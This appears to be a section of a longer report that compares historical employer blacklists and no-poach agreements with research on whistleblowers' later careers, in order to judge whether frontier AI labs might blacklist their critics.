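Companies that compete for customers and staff have sometimes secretly cooperated on hiring. British construction companies checked workers against a shared card file, Hollywood studios used lists of suspected communists, and several Silicon Valley companies agreed not to recruit each other's employees. The film producer Harvey Weinstein apparently needed only a conversation to keep someone from being hired. The cases differ in who held the information, how it reached employers and how long it stayed hidden.

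### British construction

From 1993 to 2009 a small office called the Consulting Association kept cards on building workers and charged construction companies to check applicants against them. The House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013) describes how it worked, relying heavily on the testimony of Ian Kerr, who ran it.

Kerr had previously worked for the Economic League, which kept files on union and political activists. Construction companies had formed their own group inside the League after a national strike in the early 1970s. When the League closed in 1993, many of those companies founded the association to continue the work. It bought the group's files for £10,000 with a loan from the builder Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd, whose director Cullum McAlpine became the association's first chairman.

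Members paid an annual subscription, at first £3,500, plus between £1 and £2.20 for each name. If 50 people applied for 20 jobs on a site, the personnel department would fax the names to Kerr, who compared them with his cards and telephoned back. When he found a match, he told the clerk that everyone was clear except that person, without saying what the person had supposedly done. He then rang a senior contact at the company and told him what was on the card, but the worker didn't learn that the card existed.

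The members also supplied much of the information. Kerr gathered more from socialist and anarchist papers, some of which he found in London's radical bookshops. The ICO, the data protection regulator, states in *construction employment deny list* that the people on file were often union members or had raised concerns about health and safety. One card read "ex-shop steward, definite problem".

Kerr denied that this was a blacklist, saying that he made no recommendation and the member companies made their own decisions. Some would hire a worker whose entry was old, or whose accuser they thought too harsh. The committee called Kerr's defense "evasive wordplay". Refusing to hire people based on shared information is blacklisting even if some members ignore it, though a name on a card does not prove that every member turned the person away.

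The checks were cheap enough to become routine. Skanska and its predecessors spent more than £200,000 over the years for which accounts survive, and a Skanska executive estimated from the invoices that this paid for about 66,000 checks. That is roughly £3 each, including subscriptions. A dispute on a building site could delay a contract and trigger penalty clauses. If a check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing a company a £10,000 delay, it was worth £10. The company lost almost nothing by refusing one electrician when 30 others had applied, so these workers were as easy to replace as the replaceable researcher in the earlier example.

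Alan Wainwright, a manager at a subsidiary of Balfour Beatty, wrote to his head office in 2005 alleging that the company vetted recruits for union militancy. He resigned the next year and lost a case at an employment tribunal. He told the committee that he then found himself on a blacklist and could not get work.

The Guardian published an article about blacklisting in June 2008. The regulator followed it up, traced the association to Droitwich and raided its office with a search warrant in February 2009. Investigators found cards on about 3,200 people. More than 40 companies or divisions had subscribed at some point. The investigators estimated that they took only 5–10% of the papers in the office, because the warrant covered only a blacklist of construction workers. Kerr said the papers left behind included files on environmental activists, which no longer exist.

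At first, only Kerr was punished. A court fined him £5,000 for breaking data protection law, and Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd paid the fine. Parliament outlawed blacklists of union members the following year.

The regulator then invited people who thought they might be on file to get in touch. About 2,400 telephoned, 620 of them wrote in as possible matches, and the regulator confirmed 198, only 8% of the callers and 6% of the names on file. Incomplete records explain some of the gap, and some victims had probably died or missed the announcement. Even so, many people who suspected blacklisting seem not to have been on this list, and most of those who were on it never called. An AI researcher's suspicion, or lack of it, may be an equally poor guide to whether they have been blacklisted.

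IBTimes UK's *ICO to Contact 1,200 Potential Blacklisted UK Construction Workers* reported that the companies denied legal liability but offered victims up to £100,000. In May 2016, seven years after the raid and 23 years after the association opened, the union Unite announced a settlement worth more than £10 million for 256 workers, and the companies apologized in the High Court.

Members of Parliament were still unsure how far blacklisting had extended. Building's *Full public inquiry needed as matter of urgency in next Parliament* reported that the committee called for a public inquiry in its final report, partly because blacklisting might still be going on.

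### Hollywood's anti-communist blacklist

The Hollywood blacklist began with a public announcement. In 1947 ten writers and directors refused to answer questions about their political affiliations from the House Un-American Activities Committee, which was investigating communism in the film industry. That November, 50 members of the producers' associations met at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel and issued the Waldorf Statement. They promised to dismiss or suspend any of the ten they employed, and to rehire none of them until he was acquitted or had purged himself of contempt of Congress and sworn that he was not a communist. They also said they would not knowingly employ a communist.

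Organizations outside the studios supplied most of the later names, as the literary scholar Schwartz (1999) explains in *How the Film and Television Blacklists*. In 1950 a company founded by three former FBI agents published *Red Channels*, a booklet naming 151 people in broadcasting. HUAC's reports for 1952 and 1953 named 212 people in film. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, privately gave the studios a list of about 300. The studios relied on bank loans, and banks were reluctant to finance a film that the Legion's supporters would boycott.

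Industry officials usually denied that a formal blacklist existed, but there was a procedure for getting off it. Studios asked listed employees to explain themselves in a letter, and fired those who refused. The Legion judged the letters and sent difficult cases to George Sokolsky, a newspaper columnist, who sometimes consulted the union leader Roy Brewer or the actor Ward Bond. Only 30 of the people who wrote letters failed to satisfy them. But the studios asked for letters only from people under contract, so anyone else could be on the list without knowing it and had no chance to reply.

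Clearance depended on the private judgment of a few men. Brewer rejected one screenwriter's letter as not penitent enough, and the writer stayed out of the industry from 1951 to 1955, even though he had also sent the FBI a 64-page account of his political activities. People who testified to HUAC usually had to name others to win clearance, which supplied the committee with new suspects. Some people made money from the system, including a former editor of the magazine behind *Red Channels* who charged for clearing people as a consultant.

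New York's theaters mostly avoided blacklisting. The actors' union and the theater owners had agreed not to blacklist and kept their word. But theaters were also less exposed to boycotts, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement achieved.

Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, measured the damage to people accused in the 1950s. They matched 119 accused actors with 953 former costars of similar age, sex and past success. The two groups' careers followed parallel trends until 1949. From 1950 to 1954, the accused actors appeared in about one film or television title fewer per year than their costars, a large loss when the average was 1.45. The gap closed by 1957, but it lasted longer for women. Accused writers lost even more work relative to their usual output. For actors who cooperated with HUAC, the effect was smaller and faded after about a year.

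The two economists also found that someone who had publicly opposed HUAC in the 1940s, for instance by signing an advertisement against it, was 27–32 percentage points more likely to be accused later than someone similar who had not. Protesting against the first round of punishments therefore put people at risk in the second. An AI researcher might likewise worry that publicly defending a dismissed colleague would put them at risk.

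Moviegoers do not seem to have demanded the blacklist. Tan and Wang compared films released within six weeks before or after *Red Channels* appeared, when the studios had little time to change their casts. Films associated with people named in the booklet earned no less afterward than other films. The studios apparently acted on fear of a boycott rather than experience of one. The test covers only a short period and can't show what an organized boycott would have cost, but it suggests that employers can exclude people over a risk they greatly overestimate.

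The blacklist also hurt people who were never on it. The sociologists Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied artists' employment in Hollywood films from 1945 to 1960. Having worked with a blacklisted person reduced an artist's chance of finding film work by 13%, even if they had worked together before the list existed, according to a summary by Rao's business school (Stanford GSB, 2010). A 50% chance, for example, would have fallen to about 43.5%. The reduction was 20% for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer and 9% for Oscar winners who had worked with a blacklisted person.

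These artists were not randomly assigned to their colleagues. People with similar politics may have chosen to work together, and some of the associates may have been under suspicion themselves. Tan and Wang also checked whether working with accused actors had harmed their costars, because such harm would have distorted their comparison. They found no sign of harm, even among costars who had appeared with an accused actor several times. Their test covers a different set of artists and counts television as well as film, so it doesn't refute the earlier study, but it makes the 13% figure less certain.

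A later paper, *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets*, found that as the stigma weakened, former coworkers of blacklisted artists suffered a larger employment penalty than the artists did. The proposed explanation is that employers consciously corrected for their prejudice against the artists but did not notice their prejudice against the coworkers. If something similar happened in AI, a critic's coauthors could still have trouble finding work after her own job prospects had recovered, and a colleague who foresaw this might refuse to sign her letter.

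The blacklist in film broke down in 1960, when *Spartacus* openly credited Dalton Trumbo, one of the original ten, who had spent years selling scripts under a false name. In broadcasting, a lawsuit did much to end the blacklist. The humorist John Faulk sued the people who had wrongly linked him to communism, and in 1962 a jury awarded him $3.5 million, later reduced to $550,000. After that, people who published names had to consider the damages they might owe for a mistake.

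### Harvey Weinstein's warnings

In 1998 the director Peter Jackson and the producer Fran Walsh met the actress Ashley Judd to discuss their planned *Lord of the Rings* films, which were then in development at Miramax, the company Weinstein had cofounded. They liked her and asked which of two major roles she would prefer. When they told Weinstein how much they liked her, he called her "a nightmare to work with", mentioned past trouble between her and Miramax, and urged them to stay well away from her. They did not cast her in those films or any others.

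This is Judd's account, as Judge Murguia (2020) set it out in *Judd v. Weinstein*, a ruling on whether her sexual harassment claim could proceed. The court had to presume her allegations were true at that stage, so they are not findings of fact. Judd says that a year or two before the warning, Weinstein invited her to a business meeting, received her in his hotel room in a bathrobe and asked her to watch him shower. She says she refused and got away.

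Judd did not learn why she had lost the part until December 2017, when Jackson described the warning to a reporter. He said that Miramax had also warned him against Mira Sorvino, another actress who accused Weinstein of sexual misconduct. Weinstein's spokesperson replied that New Line, a different company, had handled the casting, according to the Associated Press story *Mira Sorvino brought to tears as Peter Jackson recounts Weinstein smear campaign* (2017). Jackson stood by his account but said he had no direct evidence linking the women's allegations to what Miramax had told him. Miramax developed the films for about 18 months, so it could have given the warnings even if New Line later made the final casting decisions.

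Within days, a second director, Terry Zwigoff, said that whenever he suggested Sorvino for his 2003 comedy *Bad Santa*, Harvey Weinstein and his brother Bob hung up the phone (Mosbergen, 2017, *Second Director Says Weinsteins Blacklisted Actress Mira Sorvino From Film*). The Weinsteins' company was behind that film, so they were refusing to hire her themselves. Jackson's account is closer to informal blacklisting, because one employer's warning influenced another's decisions, apparently even after they had stopped working together.

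Jackson and Walsh had nothing to gain by punishing either actress. Weinstein's description didn't match their impression of Judd, but they had met her only briefly, and he was an influential producer who seemed to know her better. They could also cast other actresses. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, had known Barret Zoph for years when Thinking Machines accused him of misconduct, and they rejected the accusation. A warning probably does the most harm when the listener barely knows the candidate and has no reason to suspect the speaker's motives.

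Sorvino's 1996 Oscar didn't protect her from the warning. After Jackson spoke, she wrote in a post that Spin reproduced that Weinstein had derailed her career, "something I suspected but was unsure". She had been in the same position as the researcher with three unexplained rejections, but for about 19 years.

There was no file to seize, and the warning came to light because Jackson, one of its recipients, chose to talk about it. By then, dozens of women had accused Weinstein, and he could no longer hurt anyone's career. If Weinstein had stayed powerful, Jackson would have had more reason to keep quiet, or might never have connected the warning with anything improper.

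### No-poach agreements in Silicon Valley

The technology no-poach agreements involved highly paid specialists, and one of the companies, Google, now owns a frontier lab. Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled with the Justice Department in September 2010, and Lucasfilm settled that December. The government described agreements between pairs of companies, and Apple or Google was a party to all but one of them.

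The executives knew each other well. Steve Jobs ran Apple and, until Disney bought it in 2006, Pixar. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, sat on Apple's board, and Intel's chief executive sat on Google's. Intuit's chairman, Bill Campbell, sat on Apple's board while advising Google's leaders.

In February 2005 Google's cofounder Sergey Brin told colleagues that Apple's Steve Jobs had threatened "war" if Google hired members of Apple's web browser team. The two companies soon banned cold calls to each other's staff. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Jobs complained by email to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Google's head of recruiting replied that the company would fire the recruiter "within the hour".

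Competition for engineers gave the companies a motive to collude. A cold call can raise an engineer's pay even if she stays, because she learns what she could earn elsewhere and can ask her employer to match it. Her colleagues may then ask for the same. In the earlier monopsony example, a lab that paid everyone equally had to give 100 researchers a raise to hire one more. A company that stops rivals from calling its staff can avoid some of those raises.

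The executives left written evidence of the agreements even though they knew the legal risk. When a colleague asked Schmidt about sharing Google's no-call rules with competitors, he replied by email that he preferred to do it "verbally" to avoid creating "a paper trail over which we can be sued later". The Justice Department began investigating in 2009, about four years after the agreement between Apple and Google. Lawyers for the employees later obtained this email and others.

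Some companies refused to join. In 2007 Jobs proposed to Ed Colligan, chief executive of the phone maker Palm, that Apple and Palm not hire each other's employees, and hinted at patent lawsuits if Palm refused. Colligan answered that the proposal was probably illegal. Facebook turned down a request from Google to limit its recruiting and kept hiring Google's engineers. Late in 2010 Google raised all its employees' pay by at least 10%, partly to stop such departures. A new AI lab that needs researchers would have the same reason as Facebook to stay out of an agreement among established labs.

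Matthew Gibson estimated the agreements' effect on pay in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021), using salaries that employees had reported to the website Glassdoor. He compared changes in pay at the colluding companies with changes at other employers, before and after the government's investigation broke up the agreements. He found that the agreements had reduced salaries by 5.6% on average and had also lowered stock bonuses and job satisfaction. The method assumes that pay at the two groups of companies would have moved in parallel without the agreements, which is hard to guarantee because Apple and Google were growing unusually fast.

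The 2010 settlement barred such agreements for five years but imposed no fine. The employees then sued as a class of about 64,000 people. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, which Judge Lucy Koh rejected as too low, and eventually paid $415 million. Together, the settlements came to about $6,800 per person before lawyers' fees. By Gibson's estimate, that is about what someone who should have earned $120,000 was losing every year.

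The agreements applied to critics and contented employees alike, so they did not punish dissent. The case shows that rival technology executives could restrain their own recruiters for years while competing for the same people. A blacklist of critics would require more from them, because every member of a no-poach agreement saves on pay immediately, while a lab that refuses to hire a rival's critic initially gives up a good researcher.

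### How frontier AI compares

| | Record of individuals | Employers' reason to take part | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| British construction | Central card file | Fear of strikes and delays | 16 years |
| Hollywood | Several lists, some published | Fear of boycotts | Partly public from the start |
| Weinstein | None known | Trust in his warning | About 19 years |
| Silicon Valley | None; companies listed each other | Lower pay and fewer departures | About 5 years |
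| Frontier AI | None known | Differs from lab to lab | No blacklist documented |

Of the documented cases, Silicon Valley in the 2000s most closely resembles frontier AI. A few AI companies compete for the same specialists, and many of their leaders have worked together, so an executive who wanted to warn a rival about someone would know whom to call.

The labs are not known to have anything like the Consulting Association. Several belong to a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it works on safety practices and misuse threats, and there is no sign that it vets workers. The absence of such a service is weak evidence against blacklisting, because a lab would hardly need one. Construction firms paid for a card file because they hired hundreds of strangers for short jobs. A lab filling one research post can ask a few people who have worked with the candidate.

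A better reason to doubt that the labs run a blacklist is that they have no common enemy. A strike organizer could stop work at any company's site, and a boycott could hit any studio that cast an actor the boycotters objected to, but a critic of one lab may be useful to its rivals. Weinstein's warnings don't fit this reasoning, because they required only one person with a grudge and listeners who believed him.

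These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only blacklists that someone exposed. Schemes that leave records are probably easier to discover, so the known cases may make blacklists look more organized than they usually are.

The lack of any exposed blacklist in AI may be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance that the labs started one when ChatGPT appeared four years ago. If a scheme with written records had a 10% chance of exposure each year, it would have a 66% chance of still being secret, and the lack of exposure would lower the probability that it exists from 10% to about 7%. If the labs used only telephone calls, with a 2% chance of exposure each year, the probability would fall only to about 9%.

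## What happens to the careers of whistleblowers and other marked workers

We know about certain blacklists only because somebody exposed them, so we can't use them to estimate how often people who speak up lose their careers. Several researchers have tried to find out by tracking whistleblowers, mostly in government, health care and finance. Others have studied workers with a different mark on their record, such as support for a union or a customer's complaint. None of these samples consists of AI researchers, but some of the studies separate the old employer's actions from those of new employers.

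### Surveys that asked about blacklisting

Most of the whistleblowers studied by the sociologist Joyce Rothschild lost their jobs through dismissal, forced resignation or forced retirement. The rate was 69% among those who had reported only inside their organization and 84% among those who went outside it, according to *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, an interview with Rothschild (Joshi, 2005). In the early 1990s, nearly 1,000 people had called a support service whose phone number appeared in a *Parade* magazine article on whistleblowers. Rothschild obtained their numbers and built a sample of 394 whistleblowers and 218 "silent observers", who had seen wrongdoing and said nothing.

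*Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (Rothschild and Terance Miethe, 1999) also reported that 64% of the whistleblowers surveyed said they had been blacklisted from other jobs in their field. This figure comes closest to what AI critics fear, but it reflects only what the respondents believed, and they had already called a support line.

The gap between 69% and 84% is also hard to interpret. Employers may punish people more severely for reporting outside the organization, or people may report outside because they have already lost their jobs and have less to fear. The same difficulty affects a comparison that the law firm Constantine Cannon (2013) cites from an employee survey. Of those who reported wrongdoing to their supervisor, 17% said they faced retaliation, compared with 40% of those who used a company hotline. People probably turn to a hotline when their supervisor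 is part of the problem.

The more recent *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018, mostly in the United States and Britain. All 92 had left their role because of their disclosures, so the survey can't show how often whistleblowers lose their jobs. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting in their industry, 49 said they had written proof, 16 said they had verbal proof, and 22 said it had not happened to them. These answers add up to 87, so some people must have given more than one. If nobody who said it had not happened also claimed proof, 55 people (71%) reported blacklisting, ten of them with both kinds of proof.

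Written proof was three times as common as verbal proof, which is odd because a phone call is easier to make than a list. The survey's wording may explain this. A whistleblower who suspected a phone call but couldn't prove it had no obvious answer except "no", so the survey may have missed a good deal of informal blacklisting. On the other hand, nobody checked the documents, and an email in which one company refuses to hire someone doesn't show that several employers acted on shared information.

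Sixty people gave their earnings before and after. Forty earned less, nine earned the same and 11 earned more. The survey report also states that earnings fell by 67% on average, which can't be the average of the individual changes. Even if all 40 had lost their entire earnings, the average fall across the 60 people would be just under 67%, and the 11 who gained would reduce it further. The figure appears to be the share of people whose earnings fell, since 40 of 60 is also 67%.

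Whistleblowers who spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average. New employers' reluctance to hire them contributed, but so did the time they spent on the disclosure itself. One man called whistleblowing "an unpaid job", and of 61 people who estimated how long they had spent on their disclosure, 24 put it above 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

### Cases that became public

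Other researchers started from known scandals and looked up what happened to the people who exposed them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of them, and in ten of those cases the employee stayed anonymous. Of the 17 employees whose names became known, 14 (82%) lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Many said they had to change industry, and often town as well. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said that "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again."

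The 82% figure covers what old employers did. The three economists have better evidence about new ones, but it concerns auditing firms. Clients often retaliated against auditors who exposed their fraud. Half of these auditors lost the client within about a year, compared with 14–15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. A record of exposing fraud did not measurably hurt an auditor's chances with other companies that needed a new auditor, and the estimated effect was slightly positive. This finding may not apply to researchers, because a manager hiring one mostly doesn't have to consider what shareholders want, as a company choosing an auditor does.

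None of the 17 journalists in the sample who exposed fraud was demoted within a year, compared with 12% of colleagues in similar posts. Exposing wrongdoing is part of a journalist's job, and employers want journalists who are good at it.

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker looked at a wider range of wrongdoing in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, of which intelligence and energy are the most common. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

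The study gives ranges because the public record is often incomplete. It found clear evidence that whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 13 of 30 cases and couldn't rule out harm in four more, so the share harmed is between 43% and 57%. For retaliation, 17 clear cases and three possible ones give a range of 57–67%. At least five people's careers benefited, and at least seven people's were affected little or not at all.

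These ranges account only for the missing information. With only thirty cases, another random draw from the same lists could easily have given a different result. Allowing for that as well, the share of people on those lists with damaged careers could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

Beri and Baker found unjust dismissal in 20–30% of cases, which is at most nine people. Since at least 13 had damaged careers, at least four suffered that damage without a known unjust dismissal. Other employers could have rejected them, but the damage could also have come from a demotion, a resignation or a prison sentence. The sample includes Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who both went to prison for leaking secret documents.

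### Who the samples miss

Someone who reports a problem, sees her boss fix it and keeps her job will not call a support line or appear on a list of famous whistleblowers, so figures drawn from those sources can greatly overstate how common retaliation is. Suppose 22% of people who report wrongdoing meet retaliation, and 5% of them later call a support line, compared with 0.5% of those who don't meet retaliation. Out of 1,000 people who report wrongdoing, 11 who met retaliation and about four who didn't will call. Someone who surveyed only the callers would conclude that about three-quarters of whistleblowers suffer retaliation.

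CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) cites the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, in which 22% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they faced retaliation. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct, of whom only about 8% said the same. Auditors are supposed to report misconduct, so their employers have less reason to treat it as betrayal. Surveys of people in work can understate retaliation because they miss anyone who spoke up and hasn't found a job since.

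Selecting famous cases probably pushes the retaliation figures up, because whistleblowers who lose everything attract more coverage than those who are thanked. But fame can also help a whistleblower's career. Erin Brockovich, one of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample, received $2.5 million as part of her fee from the case that made her famous, and has built a career as a campaigner on it. A researcher whose complaint gets one paragraph in a trade newsletter won't have that option.

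Self-reports can also overcount or undercount blacklisting. In British construction, most people who suspected they were on the card file apparently weren't, and most of those who were on it never came forward. Overcounting is probably the larger problem in answers about blacklisting, since most job applications fail even without a blacklist, but none of these surveys compared people's suspicions with employers' records.

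Selection bias makes whistleblowing look safer than it is. Dyck and colleagues point out that people speak up when they expect to come out of it tolerably well, so those who would have suffered most stay silent. The financial analysts in their study fit this pattern. Half of those who exposed a fraud were already in a well-known ranking of the best analysts, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. Over the next two years, the whistleblowers were less likely than the other analysts to be demoted, but that result may seriously understate the risk to a junior analyst.

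Beri and Baker also note that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. People whose reports failed may have fared worse, because they had no vindication to show their next employer, or better, because their former employer had less to be angry about.

### Careers after a lawsuit

Court records avoid some of these problems because they include people nobody has heard of. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied thousands of these lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 and read the complaints of 897 employees who had first raised the problem inside their company. According to those complaints, companies fired 37% of these employees, another 7% quit, and 20% faced no retaliation. Plaintiffs have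 an incentive to mention retaliation, so 37% may be a little high, but it is still far below the rates among Rothschild's callers.

The three researchers then found 89 whistleblowers from publicly traded companies on a professional networking site and followed their careers. On average, the whistleblowers had a gap of 1.1 years before their next job. They started their most recent job about eight years after filing their lawsuits.

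| Compared with the job at the accused company | Next job | Most recent job |
|---|---|---|
| Better or equivalent | 52% | 58% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
| Not enough information | 16% | 15% |
| In a different industry | 35% | 42% |

At least half of these people therefore found work as good as what they had lost. The number who did badly is unclear, because the self-employed may have chosen consulting or may have been unable to find an employer. People whose careers collapsed are also less likely to keep up a profile on a networking site, so actual outcomes were probably somewhat worse than this sample shows.

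Dey and colleagues matched each of the 89 whistleblowers with a coworker of similar age and position at the same company. They couldn't see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. By that measure, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3–8.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, or about $5,500–6,500 a year, and the gap was still there after ten years. The true loss could be much larger, because a whistleblower whose salary halves but who stays in her house appears to have lost nothing.

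Even so, most of the 89 stayed in the same industry for their next job, which doesn't fit the idea that whistleblowers never work in their field again. *Resistance Will Be Futile* (2020) similarly argues that being known as a whistleblower can attract support, and that any stigma need not last for life.

Senior people may be an exception. Only six of the 89 came from upper management, and none of them is known to have moved to a job as good as the old one. Two took worse jobs and three became self-employed. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but one would not be surprising, because there are fewer senior posts and the people hiring for them tend to ask around first.

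### Experiments on employers

All of these studies compare people who chose to speak up with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A *correspondence experiment* avoids this problem. Researchers send employers fictitious job applications that are alike except for one randomly assigned trait, then count the replies. If the applicants with the trait hear back less often, the trait must be the reason.

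For *Hiring Discrimination Against Pro-union Applicants* (2015), Stijn Baert and Eddy Omey answered real job advertisements in Belgium with pairs of applications, one of which revealed that the applicant supported trade unions. Employers responded favorably to the pro-union applicants less often. Around half of Belgian employees belong to a union, so even a fairly ordinary sign that someone might stand up to management can keep her from getting an interview.

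Union support is the closest trait to criticism that a correspondence experiment has tested. There doesn't appear to be a published experiment on applicants who disclose that they blew the whistle, which is surprising given how many people have surveyed whistleblowers. Such an experiment would also measure only independent avoidance, because an invented applicant has no former boss to call and employers can react only to what they read in the application, as they did in Belgium.

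Researchers could not run an experiment with fictitious job applications on the frontier labs. Detecting a fall in the reply rate from 10% to 7% takes roughly 1,350 applications from marked workers and as many from unmarked ones, and there are only a few labs to send them to. A lab would also quickly notice that a fictitious applicant for a senior research post had no papers and that nobody had ever met her.

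A laboratory experiment comes closer to whistleblowing. In *Nobody likes a rat*, Ernesto Reuben and Matt Stephenson (2013) had people work in groups whose members could lie for money and report each other for lying. When the groups could choose their own members, they generally shunned people who had reported a lie, even when nobody in the group had lied. This weakens the argument that an honest lab should be willing to hire a critic because it has nothing to fear from her. The stakes were small and the participants weren't managers who needed someone's skills, but the result suggests that people may dislike an informer even when they have nothing to hide.

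Time out of work can also make a worker harder to hire. In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo (2013) sent about 12,000 fictitious resumes to employers in 100 American cities. Employers replied much less often as the applicant's current spell of unemployment grew from one month to eight. The effect was stronger where jobs were plentiful, presumably because employers there wondered why nobody had hired the person yet. A critic who spends a year fighting her dismissal could meet the same suspicion from employers who have never heard of the dispute, and the competition for AI researchers might make it worse.

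### Financial advisers with misconduct records

Any employer can look up an American financial adviser in BrokerCheck, a public database that lists each adviser's jobs, customer disputes, regulatory penalties and other disclosures. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used it to follow all US advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct.

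In the year after misconduct, 48% of advisers left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Among those who left, 44% of the advisers with misconduct found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of the others. So out of 100 advisers with new misconduct, 52 kept their jobs, about 21 moved to another firm and about 27 dropped out of the industry, at least for a while. Out of 100 advisers without new misconduct, about nine dropped out.

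The gap between 44% and 52% looks small, given that the first group had mistreated their customers. But it probably understates the penalty, because many of the advisers who left with clean records were retiring or changing careers and weren't looking for another firm. Still, nearly half of the advisers who left with misconduct records found another firm, although anyone could look up what they had done.

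The firms that hired these advisers, though, were less desirable, paid less, and already employed more advisers with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". Firms that depend on a clean reputation reject these advisers, while firms with less to lose hire them, perhaps because their customers don't check advisers' records. This can happen without firms consulting each other.

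The penalty also differed by gender. A companion paper, *When Harry Fired Sally*, found that after misconduct women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. The women's misconduct had cost less to settle, and they were less likely to offend again, so caution about future risk can't explain the difference. The gap was smaller at firms with more women in management. Managers seem to be more forgiving of people who resemble them. If AI managers are the same, a woman who criticizes a lab run mostly by men could suffer more career damage than a man who makes the same criticism.

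Advisers with misconduct records had harmed customers and were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so employers who avoided them were using good information. Labs have no comparable evidence about AI researchers who have criticized a previous lab, because nobody has measured whether they are especially likely to criticize the next one.

### From large occupations to a small one

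The advisers could move down to another firm because the United States has thousands of brokerage and advisory firms, and those near the bottom still do the same basic work as those near the top. A critic whose research needs a frontier lab's models doesn't have that option, because a smaller company can only offer her different work.

In a small field, a marked worker is also more likely to be shut out entirely by chance. Suppose that four in five employers, independently of each other, won't consider anyone with a particular mark. The chance that all of them refuse is about 1 in 70,000 in an occupation with 50 employers and 33% in one with five. This is the main reason not to take too much comfort from the advisers or the 89 whistleblowers, most of whom had many possible employers.

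Scarce skills help protect critics. The experiments on applicants mostly concern jobs that many people could do, so their results may not hold for researchers who are hard to replace. The star analysts' good fortune and the Zoph case both fit this pattern. It is unclear how far the protection extends beyond stars, and judging by the six senior managers in the False Claims Act study, rank alone may not provide it.

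The neighborhood-based estimate of 8.6% is a poor guide to the losses of a highly paid researcher whose income comes largely from shares, and who could lose far more than that by moving to a university. But she may also have enough savings to live on for a year without work, which a nurse or a clerk usually lacks. Dey and colleagues put the average expected payment to a False Claims Act whistleblower at about $140,000, although most of the lawsuits never reached a settlement. A researcher who objects to something legal, such as a rushed safety test, generally can't expect such a payment.

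Scientists who accuse colleagues of research misconduct may be a better comparison than nurses or financial advisers because, like AI workers, they work in small specialties where people know each other and depend on each other's opinion. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* summarizes a 1995 Research Triangle Institute survey of these accusers. More than 60% reported at least one bad consequence, such as colleagues shunning them or pressing them to withdraw the allegation. About 10% reported a serious one, such as losing their job or research support. Of those whose careers suffered most, fewer than 18% said they would be unwilling to come forward again.

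## What AI insiders report and where critics went next

No AI insider appears to have reported first-hand that one frontier lab rejected them for a job because they had criticized another. Insiders have publicly described losing their jobs, nearly losing their shares and seeing colleagues grow afraid to speak. These accounts all concern the lab they were leaving, so their statements about future employers are mostly expectations.

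### What insiders say about being hired again

In 2024, *A Right to Warn* came closest to reporting blacklisting, but it didn't specify which forms of retaliation its signatories feared. That September, William Saunders, who had signed it after leaving OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee he had resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about very capable AI. His reason for resigning doesn't show whether another lab would have hired him.

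Secondhand accounts of fear are easier to find. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They had worked with these people until the week before, so they may well be right. But they describe a fear of losing a job at OpenAI, and someone with that fear may still expect Anthropic or Google DeepMind to hire her.

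We would hear little about refusals even if they were common. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, and complaining publicly about one lab gives the next another reason for concern. Groups that advise insiders in confidence, such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative, may know of cases they can't publish. The managers who turned someone down would know the most. Peter Jackson eventually described the warnings he received about two actresses, but no lab manager appears to have said anything similar about a researcher.

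### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who had left OpenAI had a further reason to keep quiet. That month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested shares. Under terms like these, the researcher in the earlier example who left 18 months into a $4 million grant would also have risked the $1.5 million she had already earned.

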